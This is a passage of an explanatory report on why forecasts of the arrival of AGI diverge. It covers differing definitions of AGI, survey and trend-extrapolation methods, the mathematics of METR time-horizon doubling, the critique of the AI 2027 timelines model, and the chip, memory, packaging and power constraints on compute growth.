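# Why the arrival date of AGI is hard to predict: supply chains, computing power, discoveries and unknown unknowns

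## What a forecast of AGI predicts and what can throw it off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. A small field of forecasters tries to predict the year the first such system will exist, and officials, investors and AI laboratories plan around the forecasts. In late 2026 those forecasts are some seventy years apart. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI researchers in a large survey gave even odds that every occupation would be automatable by 2098.

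Some of that distance reflects disagreement about the technology. A good deal of it arises because forecasters use one name for several different events.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI require anything from the ability of an ordinary person to that of Einstein. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system about as able as the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI works towards a definition based on paid work, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test for it, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein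 did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

The strictest of the exact definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The experts on the institute's panel gave a median date of 2050. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a narrower milestone that should come before AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds of reaching it by mid-2028,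 a date that could easily be mistaken for an AGI forecast.

The wording of a question can shift the forecast by decades. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, the forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098, as already mentioned. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) interpret the occupation question in an earlier round as being about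 economic deployment as well as ability, which would explain part of the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that the task date has had far wider coverage than the occupation date.

Even forecasters who agree on what counts as AGI may be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; widely used products include it; and it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between these events can vary greatly. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030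 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

Price accounts for some of the delay between the first AGI and its deployment. If the first system to pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test of ability costs fifty times as much to run as the person it matches, its cost must fall tenfold to meet the institute's ceiling of five times the person's cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, the tenfold drop would take about twenty months. If the first system cost five thousand times as much as the person, the wait would be five years, even if what AI can do stayed the same.

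No wording removes all the vagueness. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and plan for it, but once inside it they cannot say at which step they entered. He thinks we have already entered the cloud. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI, though Ord sets the bar a bit higher. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking its panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. They can answer that, but they are predicting when experts will agree, which may be some time after AGI arrives.

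### The inputs to AI progress

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, and they need money for all three. Data is what a system learns from, so far largely text from the internet. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good text by training systems on data the systems generate themselves, in simulation and in the real world. Algorithms are the methods of learning, and algorithmic progress means improving those methods so that the same compute produces a more capable system.

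Compute is the computing power of specialised chips, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers divide it between training new models, running experiments to find out which methods work, and serving finished models to customers, so chips that are serving customers aren't available for experiments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that the biggest advances in algorithms have depended on large increases in hardware. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the industry's capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion in 2026. He estimates that the data centres will have to bring in about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, which is much more than they earn now.

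Forecasters often fold hardware, money and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute: the amount of computing that would give the same result if methods had stood still. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

1.5 (computation per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase a year. The factor for algorithms is the least certain of the three. Another estimate they cite is six, which alone would double the product to 22.5.

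Effective compute doesn't measure ability directly, and nobody knows how much of it AGI needs. Exponential growth in effective compute would produce exponential growth in ability if the two are proportional, but only linear growth if each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

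Research labour is an input as well, and AI has begun to supply some of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on how much of the company's research and development AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each advance could speed up the next, and a forecast that assumed the pace of human researchers would put the date too late. Wiblin is more cautious, because coding, which AI does best, is only one part of AI research and takes up less of the staff's time as machines take it over.

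### The main kinds of forecast

Sarma and colleagues review four methods of forecasting a date from this material. In an expert survey, AI researchers state when they expect a milestone. They know the technology, but none of them has a track record at predicting AGI. The method is also slow. Researchers answered the newest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

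Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of many users and score them for accuracy. Pooled predictions have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. But a forecast of AGI needs a target that the platform can check, and such a target is usually easier to reach than AGI as most people understand it, so the predicted date is earlier.

Forecasters using a compute-based model project when developers will have as much compute as AGI requires, often basing that requirement on estimates of the human brain's computation. These estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can shift the predicted date by decades.

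Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. The most-watched measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The research organisation METR measures time horizons mainly on clearly specified software tasks, so it is uncertain how far the trend applies to messier work. Forecasters also cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extrapolating a trend.

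Forecasters also combine the methods. The AI Futures Project, for instance, used the time-horizon trend in its original model to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. An error in either the time-horizon or the compute series then carries over into the forecast date.

### Reading a probability distribution

A point prediction is a single date. A probability distribution spreads the chances over many dates, and most serious forecasters have one in mind even when a newspaper prints only a year. Take an invented forecaster who, in late 2026, divides the chances like this:

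| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 14% | 29% |
| 2030 | 11% | 40% |
| 2031 | 8% | 48% |
| 2032 | 6% | 54% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 74% |
| 2041–2060 | 16% | 90% |
| after 2060, or never | 10% | |

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2029, though this forecaster sees a 71% chance that 2029 will end without AGI. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, here 2032. The 80% interval, here 2028 to 2060, runs from the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which it has a 90% chance. That leaves a 20% chance that AGI arrives outside the interval. A headline that gave only 2029 or 2032 from the table would leave out the possibility that the wait lasts more than thirty years.

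The mean, or average date, is a worse summary than the median. If the last tenth of the probability were assigned to 2200 instead of 2100, the mean would move ten years later while the median stayed the same. If some of that tenth is assigned to "never", the mean can't be calculated.

Real forecasts of AGI usually have this lopsided shape because the date cannot be much earlier than the present but has no upper limit. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also expect compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly further ahead, so the same shortfall in progress would take more years to make up, according to a reply to a reader on the project's blog. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use to decision-makers.

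Published medians can also depend on a condition that gets lost in the retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for the case in which AGI arrives before 2100 at all, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They gave 2065 as the date with a 75% chance on the same condition, or about 60% without it, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between those two years. (The arithmetic is approximate, since it combines medians from two separate questions.)

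### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the spread in a forecast comes from factors that people know about but measure badly. For example, estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixfold. Better measurement narrows the error. Until then, a forecaster can run the model with the low and high values to see how far the date moves.

Some known events could delay AGI but may not happen. Among the changes that could happen by 2035, Ord mentions a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips, and the bursting of an investment bubble. For such an event, the forecaster needs to estimate a probability and a length of delay, and should not combine them into an average delay. A 20% chance of a five-year halt adds one year to the mean date, but AGI would arrive either on the old schedule or five years after it.

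The model also leaves out causes that nobody thought of. Large language models, a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine all came in the nine years before Ord wrote, and someone forecasting AI in 2017 would be unlikely to have included all three. A forecaster can't vary the value of an unknown cause or give it a probability, and can only widen the distribution, perhaps by looking at how badly earlier forecasts missed. Once somebody identifies the cause, forecasters can give it its own probability, as they do with other known events.

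Many published dates for AGI assume that nothing will interrupt progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, gives long-range dates that apply if "science continues undisrupted". Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that investment and improvement will continue, though they grant that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could stop this. Wars, accidents and pauses would mostly delay AGI, so a reader who overlooks these conditions will tend to expect it too soon. An unexpected discovery could bring the date forward.

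## How errors in a trend turn into years

Even if nothing interrupts progress, a forecaster who extends a trend has to know where it stands now, how fast it is rising and how high it must go. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. A modest error in the time horizon's growth rate can move the predicted date by a year or more, while a threefold error in how high it must go often moves the date by only a few months.

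### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model on every task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

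Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) the curve is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are the values that best match the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6. According to the curve, the model has about a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

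The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long a task takes people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On METR's original set of tasks, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

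METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses more long tasks, puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

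### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

T = d × log2(H*/H0)

where d is the doubling time, H0 is today's horizon and H* is the horizon the forecaster thinks is enough. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly one working year, takes 7.4 of them. Counting from February 2026, METR's three doubling times lead to these dates:

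| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2024 | 89 days | late 2027 | spring 2028 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | autumn 2028 | spring 2029 |
| since 2019 | 196 days | early 2030 | late 2030 |

The predicted wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time that is 10% too short makes the wait 10% too short. Using the slowest doubling rate instead of the fastest adds more than two years. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the required horizon, H*. Tripling H* adds 1.6 doublings, which take five months at the fastest rate and ten at the slowest. Even a tenfold error in H* changes the wait by only 3.3 doublings, or between ten and 21 months.

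The three doubling times come from the same series of models, measured from three different starting points, and statistics alone can't show which will hold in the future. The 89-day figure describes the recent past best but rests on the fewest models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the fast pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

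Each figure also has its own error. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from April 2028 to May 2029 for a one-year horizon. The choice of tasks matters about as much. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 on the new one, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. At 165 days, the one-year horizon would arrive in June 2029, more than eight months later than at 131 days.

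All of these fits predate 3 March 2026, when METR removed a penalty from its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 reflects it, but the January doubling times do not, so they are probably a little short. If the horizon of the newest model in the January data drops by 20% while GPT-4's stays the same, the doubling time since 2023 grows by about 5%, which makes the autumn 2028 date about seven weeks later.

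### If each doubling is faster than the last

Suppose instead that every doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. The wait for n doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

T = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r = 0.9, each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and the 7.4 doublings to a one-year horizon take 5.4 times d. With d at 131 days, this moves the date from autumn 2028 to January 2028. If each doubling is instead 10% longer than the last (r = 1.1), the 7.4 doublings take 10.2 times d and end in autumn 2029. METR's data cover too few models to rule out either value of r.

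If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before and r is below 1, the total wait never exceeds d/(1 − r), where d is the length of the first doubling. When r is 0.9, that limit is ten times d. With d at 131 days and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. Raising the requirement from one working year to three then delays arrival by three months, compared with seven under steady growth.

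This limit became the centre of a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its forecasting models extended METR's trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave substantial weight to the case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

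The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025) that this curve reaches infinity after 45 months of progress from any starting horizon. A Reddit user tested the model by starting it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its median date for the superhuman coder was still 2035. Under steady growth with the same doubling time, the 36 extra doublings would have added more than 13 years.

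titotal also argued that METR's data, then only 11 points, could not support so particular a curve. Two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the points about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments, without endorsing any of them, and read off when each would reach the 80% horizons that two of the model's authors thought a superhuman coder needed:

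| Assumption about the trend | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| One *AI 2027* author's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

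The choice of curve matters more than the choice of horizon, even though the second horizon is about eighty times as long as the first. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, also argues that the measurements don't determine the shape of the trend.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data, but defends accelerating growth with a conceptual argument that METR's researchers had made. An AI that can do every task people can do, however long, with at least 80% success has an infinite 80% horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must at some point speed up. The write-up of the *AI 2027* model had mentioned this argument without endorsing it, because an AI's horizon stays finite if its success rate keeps falling as tasks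 get longer. titotal had rejected the argument, saying that a person given an enormous amount of time could accomplish a lot. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, now thinks success may level off above 80% or even rise, because under his definition a longer task also gives the AI more time and compute, though he grants that a very large but finite horizon is possible.

The argument is stronger evidence that the trend bends than of when it bends. Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin between horizons of weeks and horizons of months, well above the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. He also estimated how much easier later doublings should be. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied an r of about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7, and he settled on a median of 0.92. In the formula, raising r from 0.9 to 0.92 lengthens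 the wait for a one-year horizon by only 6%, but the wait for an infinite horizon by 25%.

As for the 15 nanoseconds, the forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because growing ability makes the next doubling easier. That answers the objection to the curve in principle. It also means that users cannot safely change one of the model's numbers without adjusting the others.

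titotal had found a real bug as well, in the part of the code that calculated how much AI speeds up AI research. Fixing it moved the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, the median under Lifland's assumptions went from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

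### How well METR can measure the newest models

An error in the newest models' horizons can change both today's horizon (H0) and the slope of the trend. Halving H0 alone adds only one doubling, but a flatter slope makes every doubling take longer. A line through just two models, GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, has a doubling time of 138 days and reaches 2,000 hours in November 2028. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time becomes 152 days and the date moves to June 2029. The lower starting point accounts for a little under half of the delay, and the flatter slope for the rest.

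METR gets the lower figure for Opus 4.6 when it leaves out the publicly available tasks. The figures for most other models barely change. The drop comes almost entirely from a handful of public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. A few tasks can change the result this much because METR has so few long ones. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours.

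The length of each task is uncertain too. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to subtract this noise lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though the METR researcher who made it did not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The people whose times METR measured may also be unrepresentative. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small sample of its own peers.

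The shape of the fitted curve also causes counterintuitive errors. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the new results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. *How to game the METR plot* describes a distortion in the other direction on the original tasks, only 14 of which took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

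METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for all of these other errors, and they often run from half the central estimate to double it. If a forecaster keeps the doubling time fixed, an error of that size moves the forecast date one doubling earlier or later, which is three to six and a half months.

Since the spring of 2026 the best models have been close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August it had added no later model. Starting from 12 hours in February, the slowest of the three doubling times implies a horizon of 28 hours by early October, the middle one 44 hours and the fastest 81. All three horizons are above 16 hours, so METR would need longer tasks to tell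 which doubling time is right.

### Reliability and the horizon that would be enough

An employer may want a worker who succeeds more than half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on its curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 that is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability on year-long tasks needs 10.7 doublings instead of 7.4. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, the extra 3.4 doublings take ten months at the fastest of METR's rates and 22 at the slowest. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, but also that reasonable alternative curves can double the 80% horizon of recent models, which would remove one of the extra doublings.

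Higher reliability is even harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. The gap between 50% horizons and higher-reliability horizons may also widen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% horizons will be years to decades, while 90% horizons will be more like hours or days.

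The required horizon also depends on how closely METR's tasks resemble the work in question. A computer can score every task in the set, and the people METR times are more like new hires than people who know the project. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon adds 3.3 doublings. Lifland set the required horizon for the *AI 2027* model as high as ten years partly to allow for differences between METR's tasks and real work.

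In early 2026, Kokotajlo was impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In the simple formula, taking six weeks off the doubling time shortens the wait about twice as much as cutting the requirement for what AI must be able to do to a third. Starting from 70 minutes, his old assumptions give a wait of 68 months. Lowering the requirement alone cuts this to 59 months, shortening the doubling time alone cuts it to 49, and making both changes cuts it to 43. His published dates are earlier than these because the full model allows for accelerating growth.

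Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters who disagree about acceleration can reach very different dates. The project added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies.

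The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The required level is less uncertain than with time horizons, but the present level is harder to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. Starting from 1.04, reaching 20 would take 45 months.

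All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

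## What limits the growth of computing power

METR measured its doubling times over a period when leading AI developers multiplied their compute several-fold each year. To keep up that pace, they need chips, memory, buildings and electricity to grow together, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. War or export controls could suddenly cut off supplies, but even without them, the time it takes to build factories and power stations would limit growth.

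### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Google and Amazon design most of the rest. None of these companies makes its own chips, and they rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC uses lithography machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. It then cuts the wafers into processors called logic dies.

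A die can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then uses advanced packaging to mount dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's version of this process, CoWoS, as a critical chokepoint, because conventional packaging can't make the connections dense enough.

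Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Dell then build the finished chips, or accelerators, into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres. Each chip requires far more electricity than its rated power. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that an Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip, needs 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling and supporting equipment. At that rate, one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power about 590,000 H100s.

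Most of the lead times below are estimates from Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025). The figure for memory factories comes from *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* in the newsletter Upcurious, and the one for packaging is a rough inference from how quickly TSMC eased a shortage in 2025.

| What a company needs | Typical wait |
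|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 12–18 months |
| More wafers from an upgraded factory | about 2 years |
| More wafers from a new factory | 4–5 years |
| More memory from a new factory | 2–3 years |
| More packaging capacity | about a year |
| A large order of finished chips | about 6 months |
| Installation of delivered servers | weeks to 3 months |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre | 1–3 years |
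| A large power plant | 2–3 years |
| A grid connection | depends on the local queue |

Companies can work on many of these at once, so the total wait is closer to the longest single wait than to the sum of them all. A new chip factory begun in late 2026 would reach production around 2031. Decisions companies have already made therefore largely determine the supply of chips until the end of the decade. Forecasters can look up those decisions more easily than they can look up demand.

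### The scarcest input sets the total

An accelerator with no memory is useless, and so is a memory stack with no processor. Suppose that each accelerator needs two dies, eight memory stacks and one place on a packaging line. The number of finished accelerators is then

accelerators = min(dies / 2, stacks / 8, packaging places)

In a hypothetical quarter, suppliers deliver 3.6 million dies, enough for 1.8 million accelerators, and packaging lines can handle 1.2 million accelerators. But only 8 million memory stacks are available, enough for 1 million accelerators, so the industry can finish only that many. Doubling the supply of dies would not increase output. Raising the supply of memory by half would increase output by only 20%, because packaging lines can't handle more than 1.2 million accelerators.

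Chip design also affects how many accelerators the memory supply can support. If the next accelerator needs 12 stacks instead of eight, the same 8 million stacks are enough for only 667,000 accelerators, and total computing power falls unless each one is at least one and a half times as powerful as before. Memory per accelerator is already rising. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

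Data on who buys what can show which input to AI accelerators is scarcest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Accelerator companies can get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but there are hardly any other buyers of high-bandwidth memory to outbid, so making more accelerators requires more memory factories.

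The rule holds exactly only when the proportions are fixed. In practice, designers can use less of a scarce component and developers can serve smaller models, so a shortage usually slows growth without stopping it.

### How far studies expect compute to grow

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would mean a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's. The analysts estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

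| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, for US data centres working together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass through the chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The analysts concluded that the run was probably feasible and that electricity would limit it first, followed by chips. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of the time, on 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times bigger would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, after allowing for more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training. The analysts expected the best-supplied American company to have about 8 gigawatts, with a range of 2 to 45. The high end of that range would allow a training run 100 times bigger than the low end, a difference equal to 3.3 years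 of growth at the fourfold rate.

Electricity was also the main worry in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025, the paper projected that a leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the researchers thought companies could probably find the chips and the money but perhaps not the power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was again fairly optimistic and expected compute to keep growing exponentially to 2030.

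Edelman and Ho reached a gloomier conclusion by looking at how investors behave. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a small amount of compute within days, but tens of billions of dollars' worth requires new buildings and power plants, and $300 billion's worth requires new chip factories. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time.

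In a simple model where each tenfold increase in compute takes L years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year. Edelman and Ho put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If it took one year longer, growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year, and if it took two years longer, to 1.6-fold. In their own projection, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030.

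The extra year per step is uncertain. Elsewhere, the same article gives a figure of eight months and treats four as plausible. Companies can also build faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI finished Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. The argument also applies to a developer's total compute, so the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if they take a larger share of that total.

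By late 2026 the slowdown had not reached the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists November estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. These estimates are evidence against an early slowdown but weaker evidence about the later steps, because Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, far below the level at which developers would need new chip factories.

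The world's AI computing power is growing more slowly than that of these two companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of AI computing power, which has grown an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, will eventually grow at that rate too.

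OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world only while other users still have compute to give up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, with fourfold growth at the two companies and threefold growth worldwide, the share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

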